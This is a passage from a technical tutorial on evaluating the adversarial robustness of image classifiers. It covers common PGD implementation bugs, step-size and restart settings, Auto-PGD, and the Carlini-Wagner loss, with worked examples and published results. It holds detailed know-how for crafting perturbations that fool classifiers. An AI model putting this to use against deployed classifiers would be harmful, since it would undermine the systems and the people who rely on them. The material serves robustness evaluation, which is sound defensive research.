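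The third step would have taken a to 0.12, but the clip holds it at 0.10. The fourth step reaches exactly 0.2, which is not enough, so we would have counted this image as robust if we had stopped there. The fifth step succeeds. The seventh reaches the corner (0.10, −0.10), which has the highest loss anywhere in the box, and further steps change nothing.

The starting point hardly matters in this example. The gradient for a is positive throughout the box, so a always rises to 0.10 and b then falls to −0.10, within ten steps from any start. With real losses, the starting point usually matters more.

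### Raw pixels and the right scale

Most image networks first normalise pixel values between 0 and 1 by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation (0.485 and 0.229 for the red channel in the usual ImageNet settings). The attacker should treat this normalisation as the first layer of the network, and compute gradients, take steps and apply limits on the raw pixels. Kim gives users of the Torchattacks library this instruction in *Adversarial-Attacks-PyTorch*. SecML's *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet* passes the normaliser to the model wrapper so that the limit applies to the untransformed image.

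If the program attacks the normalised image instead, the signs of the gradient are still right, because dividing by a positive number cannot change them, but the step size and epsilon are on the wrong scale. A change of 8/255 in the normalised red channel is only about 1.8 levels out of 255 in the actual picture, so the attack is more than four times weaker than reported. Clipping normalised values to between 0 and 1 is a separate error. These values run from about −2.1 to 2.2, so the clip sets everything darker than the mean to 0, and accuracy collapses for reasons unrelated to the attack. Running the code with epsilon = 0 reveals the clipping error, since the result should then equal the clean accuracy.

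Some papers deliberately use a pixel scale other than 0 to 1, so the reader has to convert epsilon. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) uses an epsilon of 0.03 with a pixel range of −1 to 1 for one dataset and −2 to 2 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On a scale from 0 to 1, that epsilon is 0.015 for the first range and 0.0075 for the second. On CIFAR-10, this allows less than a quarter of the change that the familiar 8/255 (0.031) does, although 0.03 looks almost the same.

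Confusing the 0–1 and 0–255 pixel ranges produces cruder errors. With epsilon = 0.031 on images stored as 0 to 255, the attack does almost nothing and accuracy stays at its clean value. With epsilon = 8 on images stored as 0 to 1, the ball contains every possible image, so accuracy falls to about zero. The problem is obvious on looking at an attacked image.

### Evaluation mode

During training, dropout switches off random units, and batch normalisation rescales activations using the statistics of the current batch. An attack should run with the network in evaluation mode, which disables dropout and makes batch normalisation use stored averages instead. Kim leaves training mode off by default but provides a switch, because some recurrent networks cannot compute gradients in evaluation mode. Dropout and batch normalisation can stay in evaluation mode even when the rest of the network is in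 training mode.

If the network stays in training mode, dropout gives the attacker the gradient of a slightly different network at every step, and batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch. The symptoms are results that change with the batch size, and images that fool the network during the attack but not in a separate test afterwards. The forward passes may also update batch normalisation's stored averages, which changes the network's clean accuracy.

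Unexplained variation between runs is a reason for suspicion. FGSM has no random element, so it should give the same result every time on a fixed network and fixed images. But when Carlini (2019) ran the DEEPSEC platform's FGSM code 16 times for *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, the success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Carlini does not identify the cause, which could be harmless, such as a random choice of test images.

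### The last point or the best point

*pgd_attack.py*, a copy of the code that Mądry's group published for its CIFAR-10 challenge, follows steps 1 to 6 almost line for line. It then returns the last point without checking whether the network misclassified any earlier one. With a fixed step size, an attack can cross a decision boundary repeatedly and end at a point that the network classifies correctly.

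Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found the same behaviour in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. They call it a silent success when the path contains an adversarial example but the returned point is not one. When they repeated the original evaluations of two defences, this happened on 23% and 33% of the images. Both defences make the loss jagged or random, so one would expect the hopping to be worst there. A 100-step attack produced no silent successes on an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one, where PGD already works well.

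Comparing libraries would not have revealed this error, because programs that all return the last point can agree and still be wrong. Kim ran PGD from Torchattacks, Foolbox and ART on the first 50 CIFAR-10 images and got identical accuracies from all three: 0% for an ordinary network, and 44% and 58% for two adversarially trained ones. This is some evidence that the basic loop is correct. Libraries can also disagree. *AttackBench* (2024) scored implementations of Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, on how close they came to the best known result. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the sum of the changes, the original code scored 90.9% and the ART version 26%.

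### Stopping early and rounding

An attacker who is measuring only robust accuracy can stop on an image at the first success, because one misclassified point in the ball is enough to count the image as not robust. In the two-pixel example, the attacker would stop at step 5, with L = 0.212. Continuing to L = 0.230 is better for adversarial training, which needs a high loss, or for transfer to another network. If a program stops early and then reports average losses or confidences, it will make the attack look weaker than it is.

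A larger margin also helps if the attack has to work after the image is saved. An ordinary image file stores whole levels from 0 to 255, while the attack works with fractions, so saving shifts each value by up to half a level. This rounding can undo an attack that only just crossed the decision boundary. Saving the image, reloading it and classifying it again shows whether the attack still works. With epsilon = 8/255, rounding to the nearest level keeps the image inside the ball, because the limits are whole levels. With epsilon = 0.03, or 7.65 levels, a change at the limit rounds to 8 levels and leaves the ball, so the program has to round the value towards the original.

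The program should round pixel values to whole levels only after the last step, because rounding after every step undoes any step smaller than half a level. Rounding inside the model is just as harmful, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes this problem in SABRE, a defence that processes the image before classifying it. One version of SABRE's code rounded inputs to eight levels, so PGD made no progress and the defence appeared to have 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Carlini removed the rounding during the attack and restored it for the final test, accuracy fell to 0%.

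### Sign errors

A targeted attack lowers the loss for the target class instead of raising the loss for the true class, and step 7 tests whether the network predicts the target. Library code often handles both cases with one loss and a change of sign, and the sign is easy to get backwards. In the two-pixel example, an untargeted attack with a minus sign would move to (−0.1, −0.1) and lower the loss by 0.33.

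If a network becomes more accurate under attack, something is wrong, but the fault may lie in the model rather than the attack code. In the last version of SABRE that Carlini examined, the supplied PGD attack raised accuracy to 100%, and making the step size negative brought it down to 4%. Carlini does not determine the cause, but suggests that retraining may have made the model's gradients point backwards.

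Leaving out the sign is a harder mistake to notice. If the gradient's entries are around 0.001 and the step size is 0.01, then 50 steps move a pixel by about 0.0005, so the largest change from x is far below an epsilon of, for example, 0.031. Pintor and colleagues re-examined a defence whose evaluation contained this mistake. Its robust accuracy on 100 images fell from 77% to 1% when the sign was restored and the number of steps was doubled to 100.

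If the loop never recomputes the gradient, every step goes in the same direction. An attack that starts at the original image then ends at the same point as FGSM after enough steps, so the model's accuracy is identical under both attacks.

### Tests that expose a broken attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists several checks that need no knowledge of the code. An iterative attack should beat a one-step attack. Increasing epsilon should raise the success rate, and a very large epsilon should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. The attack should also succeed on a similar network without the defence. According to the paper, passing these checks proves little, since a completely ineffective defence might pass them all.

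Some published results have failed these checks. DEEPSEC reported success rates of 82.4% for PGD and 75.6% for BIM on MNIST at epsilon = 0.3, where earlier work had reached 100%. It also reported less success at epsilon = 0.6 than at 0.2. Carlini points out that this cannot be right, because every image in the smaller ball is also in the larger one. The SABRE paper reported higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under FGSM.

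### What a full evaluation costs

Take 20 steps and 10 restarts on 10,000 images, with no early stopping. The gradient calculations alone come to

20 × 10 × 10,000 = 2,000,000

forward passes and as many backward passes, counting one image at a time. Testing the last point of each run adds 100,000 forward passes, and the initial check of clean accuracy adds 10,000. The total is 2.11 million forward and 2 million backward passes.

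A backward pass takes roughly as long as one forward pass, or two if the program also computes gradients for the weights, which the attack does not need. The whole attack therefore takes about 400 to 600 times as long as measuring clean accuracy, or about 70 to 100 minutes if that measurement takes ten seconds.

Dropping images as soon as the network misclassifies them avoids much of this computation. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network in the previous section had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% after a 20-step attack. The first run would attack 8,730 images and the other nine at most 4,580 each, for a total of about 1 million gradient calculations instead of 2 million. For the network with ordinary training, the total would be about 250,000.

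Stopping within a run saves more, mainly on weak models. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded the step at which 20-step PGD first fooled three small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The network with ordinary training typically failed at the first update. The network trained against the largest perturbations withstood all 20 steps on many images, so stopping early saves nothing on those images.

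## Choosing the step size, the number of steps and the restarts

The compute an attack needs is proportional to the number of steps and the number of restarts, but doesn't depend on the step size. A poor step size can still waste all of that compute. The most basic mistake is a step size too small to get from the original input to the boundary of the ball, which can be caught by multiplying the step size by the number of steps and comparing the result with the ball's radius.

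### How far the attack can travel

A coordinate moves by at most alpha in one step, so after N steps it is at most N · alpha from its starting value. If the attack starts at the original image, N · alpha needs to be at least epsilon, or no coordinate can change by the full epsilon. A random start may put a coordinate at −epsilon when the loss is highest at +epsilon, so N · alpha needs to be at least 2 · epsilon for the attack to be able to cross the box from any start.

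The table applies this test to Kurakin's BIM and to four settings that Mądry and colleagues used:

| Setting | Start | Reach | Reach needed | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, epsilon = 8: 10 steps of 1 | original image | 10 | 8 | yes |
| CIFAR-10 training, epsilon = 8: 7 steps of 2 | random | 14 | 16 | no |
| CIFAR-10 testing, epsilon = 8: 20 steps of 2 | random | 40 | 16 | yes |
| MNIST, epsilon = 0.3: 40 steps of 0.01 | random | 0.4 | 0.6 | no |
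| Tests at many epsilons: 100 steps of 2.5 · epsilon/100 | random | 2.5 · epsilon | 2 · epsilon | yes |

The last row is the best rule of thumb of the five because the step size scales with epsilon. Mądry and colleagues chose it so that the attack could reach the edge of the ball from any starting point and then move along it. Crossing the ball from one side to the other takes 80 of the 100 steps, which leaves 20 to spare.

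How much harm does a shortfall do? If the random start is uniform and the reach is less than 2 · epsilon, the share of coordinates that cannot get to the limit they are heading for is

1 − N · alpha / (2 · epsilon)

For seven steps of 2 at epsilon = 8, the share is 12.5%, and those coordinates stop at most two levels short, a small loss that is tolerable in training. For 40 steps of 0.01 at epsilon = 0.3, the formula gives a third, but this is an overestimate on MNIST. Pixel values can't be negative, so a black pixel can only range from 0 to 0.3, and 40 steps can move it by up to 0.4. Only grey pixels, with values between 0.1 and 0.9, have an interval wider than 0.4.

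An attack can pass the test and still be weak. In the two-pixel example of the previous section, three steps of 0.04 had a reach of 0.12, more than the epsilon of 0.10, but the attack needed five steps because the second pixel had to reverse direction. Every sign change in a gradient entry uses up reach in this way, so a sensible setting has a reach well above the minimum.

### A PGD attack that was weaker than FGSM

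An attack whose steps add up to less than epsilon can do worse than a single step of size epsilon. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, came across this with a small neural network that detects intrusions in network traffic. Their data, UNSW-NB15, describes each connection by 43 numerical features. They rescaled every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and attacked the model at ten values of epsilon, evenly spaced from 0 to 0.30. Their robustness index is the average accuracy over that range, so a lower index means a stronger attack.

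In their earlier work, FGSM had given an index of 0.692 and PGD one of 0.733. On a set of phishing web addresses the gap was wider, 0.610 against 0.725. Reviewers found this odd, since PGD is supposed to refine FGSM. Rajhans and Khawarev therefore kept the number of steps at ten and tried five step sizes. The middle columns below are worked out from their settings, assuming that the attack starts at the original record:

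| Attack on UNSW-NB15 | Reach | Epsilons beyond the reach (of 10) | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | epsilon | 0 | 0.713 |
| PGD, step 0.005 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.776 |
| PGD, step 0.01 (their default) | 0.10 | 6 | 0.761 |
| PGD, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.724 |
| PGD, step 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.679 |
| PGD, step 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.674 |

PGD overtook FGSM at the first step size for which the step size times the number of steps was at least as large as every epsilon tested. Doubling the step size again lowered the index by only 0.005. These results come from single runs on one small network, but the index fell with every increase in the step size.

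Rajhans and Khawarev explain the weakness differently. They argue that at a small epsilon, such as 0.033, ten steps of 0.01 overshoot the ball, and that repeated clipping keeps the attack from ever reaching the boundary. They write that at epsilon = 0.30 the ten steps add up to epsilon and PGD is strong again.

Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, so the attack falls short at large epsilons and covers only a third of the allowed distance at epsilon = 0.30. At epsilon = 0.033, overshooting does no harm because clipping puts any value past the limit exactly on the limit. For every epsilon above 0.10, the clip never takes effect and PGD follows the same path, so its accuracy curve has to be flat from there on, while FGSM keeps taking longer steps. A curve that flattens well above zero as epsilon grows is a good reason to check whether the steps can add up to epsilon.

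Ten steps of 0.01 would fall short on images too, because the calculation doesn't depend on the kind of data. They are therefore also wrong to call the effect specific to rescaled tabular data.

They advise setting the step to epsilon divided by the number of steps, separately for each epsilon. This is better than a fixed 0.01, but the steps then add up to exactly epsilon, so a coordinate whose gradient changes sign even once stops short of its limit. Mądry and colleagues multiplied the step by 2.5, which avoids the problem without extra computation.

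### No fixed step suits every model

Among step sizes with ample reach (step size times number of steps), the best one depends on the model. The fullest comparison is in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, where Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein ran cross-entropy PGD on 43 networks from published defence papers. They used 100 iterations and five restarts, with step sizes of epsilon/10, epsilon/4 and 2 · epsilon. Even the smallest of these has a reach of 10 · epsilon.

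Here are the robust accuracies for four CIFAR-10 networks at epsilon = 8/255. They come from papers by Mądry and colleagues (PGD training), Shafahi and colleagues (a cheaper form of adversarial training), Zhang and Wang (feature scattering), and Mustafa and colleagues (a restriction on the network's hidden layers):

| Network | Step epsilon/10 | Step epsilon/4 | Step 2 · epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
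| PGD training | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% |
| Cheaper adversarial training | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% |
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% |
| Restricted hidden layers | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% |

Each of the three step sizes is the best choice for at least one network. On the PGD-trained network, the choice hardly matters as long as the step is not very large. On the feature-scattering network, an ordinary step size of epsilon/10 would have overstated robustness by ten points.

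Surprisingly, a sign step of 2 · epsilon can work even though it is as wide as the whole box. From anywhere in the box, it takes each coordinate to one of its two limits (unless that coordinate's gradient is zero). The attack therefore jumps from corner to corner, using the gradient at each one to choose the next. With 100 iterations and five restarts, it can try up to 500 corners for each image. Croce and Hein liken this to an informed random search.

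On a smooth loss, short steps make steady improvements that a jump across the box often loses. But a defence can leave the loss covered with small bumps. Short steps then end on the nearest bump, whereas long jumps sample points all over the box, and the gradient only has to make them somewhat better than random guesses. Croce and Hein think it likely that the defences on which the huge step won had distorted the loss in this way. They did not test this directly, but results from AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients, support their explanation. AutoAttack lowered the feature-scattering network's accuracy to 36.64%, so even the best step size in the table overstated its robustness by about 20 points.

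The huge step is not a safe default either. On an ensemble of networks by Pang and colleagues, tested at epsilon = 0.02, accuracy under attack was 17.23% with the huge step and 5.96% with a step of epsilon/4.

### How Auto-PGD sets its own step

A fixed step can also overshoot, because the sign step moves a coordinate by the full alpha however close it already is to the best value. Suppose the loss is highest when a coordinate has changed by 0.05, and the attack takes steps of 0.04 from zero. The change goes to 0.04, then 0.08, then back to 0.04, and keeps alternating without getting closer than 0.01 to the best value. Steps of 0.02 from 0.04 alternate between 0.06 and 0.04, while a step of 0.01 from 0.04 reaches 0.05. Long steps are useful for finding the right region and short ones for finishing, so it makes sense to shorten the step during the run.

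Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein introduced in the same paper, does this automatically. The user supplies only the loss and the number of iterations. The algorithm runs as follows in the L-infinity ball.

APGD first takes one ordinary sign step with step size eta = 2 · epsilon, then stores whichever of the starting point and the new point has the higher loss.

**Momentum.** From then on, each iteration first computes an ordinary PGD step,

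z = Proj( x_k + eta · sign(g_k) )

and then mixes it with the previous move:

x_(k+1) = Proj( x_k + 0.75 · (z − x_k) + 0.25 · (x_k − x_(k−1)) )

Momentum damps the jumping that a large step causes. It gives the new step a weight of 0.75 and the previous move a weight of 0.25. Suppose epsilon is 8 levels, a coordinate has just jumped from −8 to +8, and the gradient now points back down. Plain PGD with the same step would return the coordinate to −8. With momentum, the change is 0.75 · (−16) + 0.25 · 16 = −8, so the coordinate ends at 0.

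After every iteration, APGD stores the new point if its loss is the highest so far. With cross-entropy, a program should still store any misclassified point separately, for the reason given in the previous section.

At certain iterations, called checkpoints, APGD tests whether to halve the step size. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6 percentage points. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

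**When to halve.** APGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. In the first 22 iterations, that means 16 or fewer.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles. If the objective rises for three steps, falls back on the fourth and repeats this pattern, the success rate is exactly 75%, so the attack passes the first condition without making progress. After APGD halves the step size, it doesn't apply the second condition for one interval.

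Whenever APGD halves the step size, it returns to the best point found so far. Shorter steps cover a smaller area, so it makes sense to search around the best candidate.

In a run of 100 iterations at epsilon = 8/255, APGD starts with steps of 16 pixel levels. If it halves the step at every checkpoint, its last few steps are an eighth of a level, but the step stays long if the loss keeps rising.

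APGD sets its checkpoints as fractions of the total number of iterations, so the first 100 iterations of a 1,000-iteration run differ from a 100-iteration run. The longer run explores with long steps for at least 220 iterations, and its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. The result of a long run stopped partway is therefore not a valid result for a shorter run.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, which used the three step sizes above with and without momentum. Each attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. APGD reduced robust accuracy further than the best of the six on 32 of the 43 networks with cross-entropy, and on 37 with the CW loss, which the next section introduces. The comparison is demanding because they chose the best of the six for each network after the runs.

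APGD's average improvement over PGD is small. The version of PGD that most often did best, with momentum and a step size of epsilon/4, left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, compared with 54.00% for APGD. APGD is worth using mainly because the user doesn't have to choose the step size.

APGD can still be weaker than plain PGD. On the feature-scattering network it left 62.03% accuracy, against 57.31% for plain PGD with the huge step. Momentum may be part of the reason, since adding it to PGD with the huge step raised the accuracy there to 61.15%. Most of the cases where APGD did worse were on networks of this kind, where making large jumps works better than increasing the loss steadily.

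*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes the rules with the same first step and 75% threshold. It also calls accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes APGD, the principal metric in robustness benchmarks.

### What more steps buy, and what more restarts buy

One run of 100 steps takes about as much compute as five runs of 20. More steps let a run increase the objective further, while restarts let the attack search from other starting points.

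Extra steps stop helping quite soon. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 iterations of PGD with momentum on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using seven fixed step sizes between epsilon/100 and 2 · epsilon. The loss levelled off after a few iterations for all but the smallest step sizes, which gave no better results in the end. They conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. PGD-1000 with a fixed step size may be hardly stronger than PGD-50.

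Restarts help on images where a run sometimes succeeds. If a single run fools the network on a certain image with probability p, then r independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^r. For p = 0.1, this probability is 35% with ten runs and 12% with 20. For p = 0.01, it is 82% with 20 runs. When almost every run gets stuck, changing the step size or the loss is a better use of the computation than adding restarts.

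On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues found that using 20 restarts lowered accuracy more than increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100. For their CIFAR-10 network, they chose 20 steps with a step size of 2 because other settings did not lower accuracy much further.

Many recent papers increase the number of steps and restarts as a check. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a form of adversarial training, tests its CIFAR-10 networks with 40 steps of 0.01 and five restarts at epsilon = 8/255. The combined length of the 40 steps is more than six times the width of the box. More steps or more restarts lowered the robust accuracy only slightly, and the paper takes this as a sign that the attack is near its full strength and that the model does not obscure its gradients.

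Only the first half of that inference is sound. One of the networks that Croce and Hein tested, by Atzmon and colleagues, kept exactly 78.94% accuracy under cross-entropy PGD with all three step sizes, with and without momentum, and under APGD as well. Few results could look more stable. The same attacks on the CW loss left only about 40%. A stable figure means that this attack has nothing more to find, and another attack may find a great deal. (*MemLoss* also reports AutoAttack results, which are better evidence.)

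Restarts matter less if the aim is only to rank similar models. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared two kinds of attention layer on four image datasets. Using three random starts per image raised the attack's success rate but did not change which kind of layer was more vulnerable. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 image encoders under ten-step PGD, with perturbations limited to an L2 ball instead of an L-infinity ball. The rankings with one restart and with five had a correlation above 0.97, where 1 means the same order.

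This reassurance does not apply to models that resist attack in different ways. With five restarts and any of the three step sizes, the feature-scattering network appears far more robust than the PGD-trained one. AutoAttack reverses the order, giving the feature-scattering network a robust accuracy of 36.64% and the PGD-trained network 44.04%.

### Loss curves and the moment of failure

Recording the loss and the predicted class after every step can show whether a run was long enough. If the average loss is still rising at the end, or if the model first misclassifies some images in the last few steps, the attack needs more steps or longer ones. If all the misclassifications in a 20-step run first appear within five steps, the other 15 steps were probably unnecessary.

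Durgule studied whether such records also show how robust a model is, using the three Fashion-MNIST networks from the previous section. One had ordinary training, and the other two had PGD training at epsilon = 0.1 and 0.2. The attack took 20 steps of epsilon/4. Durgule used three restarts to measure accuracy, but recorded the path from a single random start for 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The loss levelled off before the 20th step.

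Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably separate strong models from weak ones, but the evidence does not establish this because it compares losses and accuracies at different values of epsilon. At epsilon = 0.1, the two robust networks had similar loss curves, with final averages of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts these with the networks' accuracies at epsilon = 0.2, which were 8.35% and 68.24%. At epsilon = 0.1 the accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so the losses ought to be similar. The conclusion may well be right anyway, since a high cross-entropy is not the same thing as a wrong answer.

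Durgule found the step of first failure more informative. On the network trained at 0.1, the failures were scattered over the run, between the extremes that the previous section described for the other two networks. Part of this contrast just restates robust accuracy, which counts the images that never fail. The two robust networks also probably couldn't differ much at epsilon = 0.1, because, judging by their accuracies, about 85% and 89% of the images they classified correctly at the start withstood even the attack with three restarts.

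A third measurement is more useful for choosing settings. Durgule measured how well the gradients at consecutive steps agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Early in the attack, the average was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 but only 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. When gradients change direction this quickly, coordinates are likely to reverse more often, so the step size times the number of steps needs to exceed the radius of the ball by a wider margin.

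All these results come from one dataset and one small architecture with two convolutional layers, so the numbers may not apply to larger models. Keeping the records takes almost no resources.

### Settings to start from

The step size should be a fraction of epsilon, so that it changes when epsilon does. The intrusion study went wrong because it used the same step size for ten different values of epsilon.

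For an unfamiliar kind of model, a small search over step sizes and numbers of steps is worthwhile. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, tried 10, 20 and 30 steps with step sizes of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 for every epsilon, on 1,000 images and with three random starts. A precaution that takes less compute is to run two step sizes and keep the better result for each image, as *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* does with epsilon/4 and epsilon/10. Ten steps of epsilon/10 can move a pixel by at most epsilon, though, so that step size needs at least 20 steps to be able to cross the ball, which is 2 epsilon wide.

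Tuning an attack on the test images is legitimate, unlike tuning a classifier on them, because every adversarial example the attack finds is a real error, whichever settings produced it. However, comparisons between models can be misleading, since a model attacked with more care will look less robust than its rivals.

The settings below are starting points for an L-infinity attack. For any accuracy figure that matters, the attacker should then double the number of steps and restarts, and distrust the original figure if accuracy falls by more than a few tenths of a percentage point.

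| Purpose | Steps | Step size | Random starts | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 7 to 10 | epsilon/4 | 1 | Each image gets a new random start in every pass through the data, so restarts add little. |
| Quick check during development | 20 | epsilon/4 | 1 | The reach is 5 · epsilon, and one run is enough to expose a weak model. |
| Published figure, with APGD | 100 | automatic, from 2 · epsilon | 5 | APGD beat the best fixed step on most networks, and there is no step size to get wrong. |
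| Published figure, with plain PGD | 100 | epsilon/4 and epsilon/10, keeping the better result per image | 5 for each | Either step can be the better one, and both have ample reach. |
| Unfamiliar defence | 100, in addition to one of the two rows above | 2 · epsilon | 5 | Short steps may get stuck on small bumps that long jumps pass over. |

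## Replacing cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner objective

A better step size, more steps or more restarts help PGD maximise its loss, but this is of little use if a high loss is a poor predictor of misclassification. In the previous section, a network by Atzmon and colleagues looked about twice as robust under cross-entropy PGD as under the same attacks with the CW loss. The CW loss comes from an attack published by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner in 2016 that was not a form of PGD.

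### The original attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted to break defensive distillation, a training method that had apparently cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack is targeted and has no epsilon. It looks for the smallest change d that makes the network assign the image to a chosen class t:

minimise D(x, x + d), where the network classifies x + d as t and all pixel values stay between 0 and 1

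D is a measure of distance. Standard optimisers cannot easily handle the condition on the class, so Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the network predicts t. They then minimised a weighted sum:

D(x, x + d) + c · f(x + d)

If the weight c is too small, the optimiser stays near the original image and never reaches class t. If c is too large, the distance has too little influence on the optimisation. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore used a binary search to find the smallest c that works. When they compared objectives, each search had 20 rounds of 10,000 Adam steps, or 200,000 gradient calculations for one image and one target. Adam is a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each coordinate.

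They tried seven choices of f on 1,000 MNIST examples. These are the results for a randomly chosen target class, with p_t and z_t for the target's probability and logit. The distances are Euclidean and cover successful attacks only:

| Objective f | Success rate | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy of the target class | 100% | 4.35 |
| Largest other probability minus p_t, cut off at zero | 44% | 3.22 |
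| The same gap in probabilities, smoothed | 44% | 3.47 |
| 0.5 minus p_t, cut off at zero | 55% | 4.03 |
| A shifted logarithm of p_t | 100% | 3.58 |
| Largest other logit minus z_t, cut off at zero | 100% | 3.47 |
| The same gap in logits, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 |

Four objectives always succeeded, and of these the gap in logits produced the smallest changes to the image. The same gap in probabilities failed more than half the time, although it is positive for exactly the same images.

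Carlini and Wagner explain this by how fast the probabilities change. Near a correctly classified image, p_t is almost zero and hardly changes, so c has to be very large before the optimiser moves. Once p_t starts to rise, the same c is far too large. They report an average gradient of 2^−20 at the original image and 2^−1 at the nearest adversarial example, a factor of about half a million. The target's logit changed almost linearly along the line between the two images, so a single c can work along the whole path.

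They give the same explanation for cross-entropy, but it is less convincing there. The derivative of −log p_t with respect to z_t is −(1 − p_t), which is close to −1 when p_t is small. Cross-entropy also did much better than the probability gap, since it never failed and its distances were only about a quarter longer than the best.

To keep pixel values valid, Carlini and Wagner optimised a new variable w instead of the image:

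x_i + d_i = (tanh(w_i) + 1) / 2

Carlini and Wagner write each pixel value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for every w, so the optimiser never has to clip. They were concerned that clipping disturbs optimisers with momentum, but it made little difference in practice. With the best objective, the mean distance was 3.41 with plain clipping and 3.47 with tanh. They call the clipping version "projected gradient descent", but it projects only onto the pixel range and sets no epsilon bound on the perturbation.

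### The L-infinity version

If D is the largest change to any pixel, gradient descent works badly, because the penalty acts on only one pixel at a time. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49. The penalty reduces the change at the first pixel but does not stop the other from growing to 0.51. On the next step the penalty acts on the second pixel and the first can grow again, so the optimiser can go back and forth indefinitely.

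Carlini and Wagner therefore penalised every change larger than a threshold tau:

c · f(x + d) + sum over i of max(0, |d_i| − tau)

Tau starts at 1. For each tau, c starts very small and doubles until the attack succeeds. If all the changes are then smaller than tau, the attacker multiplies tau by 0.9 and continues from the solution just found. Otherwise the search ends. Getting from 1 to below 8/255 takes 33 reductions. The formula in the paper lacks the absolute value, so code that followed it literally would not penalize a change of −0.5. Villalba (2020) includes the absolute value in *hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_linf*.

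In the L-infinity case, the Carlini-Wagner attack gained little over repeated sign steps. With random targets on CIFAR-10, its largest change to an image averaged 0.013, compared with 0.014 for Kurakin's iterative method with a search for the smallest epsilon that worked. When only the easiest target for each image counted, Kurakin's method did slightly better, with 0.0078 against 0.0092.

### Two attacks called "CW"

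CW-PGD keeps the difference between logits from the Carlini-Wagner attack and drops nearly everything else. The L-infinity ball already limits the size of the change, so the attack needs no distance term, no c and no tau, and it clips instead of using tanh. It follows the same PGD procedure as before but backpropagates a different loss, and each step takes about as much compute as with cross-entropy. Mądry and colleagues included this loss as an option in the code for their MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges.

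Papers and libraries often write just "CW" for either attack, even under an L-infinity heading. The settings usually show which one they mean:

| | Original Carlini-Wagner attack | CW-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | As small as the search can make it | At most epsilon, fixed in advance |
| Typical settings | Initial c, learning rate, thousands of iterations | Epsilon, step size, 10 to 100 steps |
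| Usual result | Success rate and mean distance | Robust accuracy at epsilon |

The attack labelled "cw-linf" in Villalba's code is the original Carlini-Wagner attack, since its settings include a learning rate, an initial c and the factors for changing c and tau, but no epsilon. The CW class in adversarial-attacks-pytorch, the Torchattacks code, minimises a squared Euclidean distance plus c times the objective, so it is neither CW-PGD nor an L-infinity attack. A row marked "CW" with an epsilon of 8/255 and 20 steps is almost certainly CW-PGD. The *cifar10 challenge* leaderboard uses the clearer label "20-step PGD on the CW loss".

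The confusion can make a model seem more robust than it is. An attack that minimises Euclidean distance may change a few pixels by more than epsilon, even if another adversarial example lies inside the box. It would then be wrong to count the image as robust at that epsilon.

### The CW loss and its targeted form

For an image x with true class y, the CW loss is

CW(x, y) = (largest z_i among the classes i other than y) − z_y

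If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is the true one, the loss is 1 − 2 = −1. The loss is negative when the classification is correct, positive when it is wrong, and zero at a tie, which *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) counts as an error.

If the ball contains an adversarial example, the highest CW loss in the ball is positive, so an attacker who could find the true maximum would always find an adversarial example. Cross-entropy, as shown earlier, offers no such guarantee. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a case with two input coordinates in which the point that maximizes cross-entropy is still classified correctly, while a search based on the margin between logits finds an error. PGD rarely finds the exact maximum of either loss, so the guarantee is a reason to try the CW loss but doesn't prove that CW-PGD is the stronger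 attack.

A targeted version of CW-PGD usually maximises

z_t − z_y

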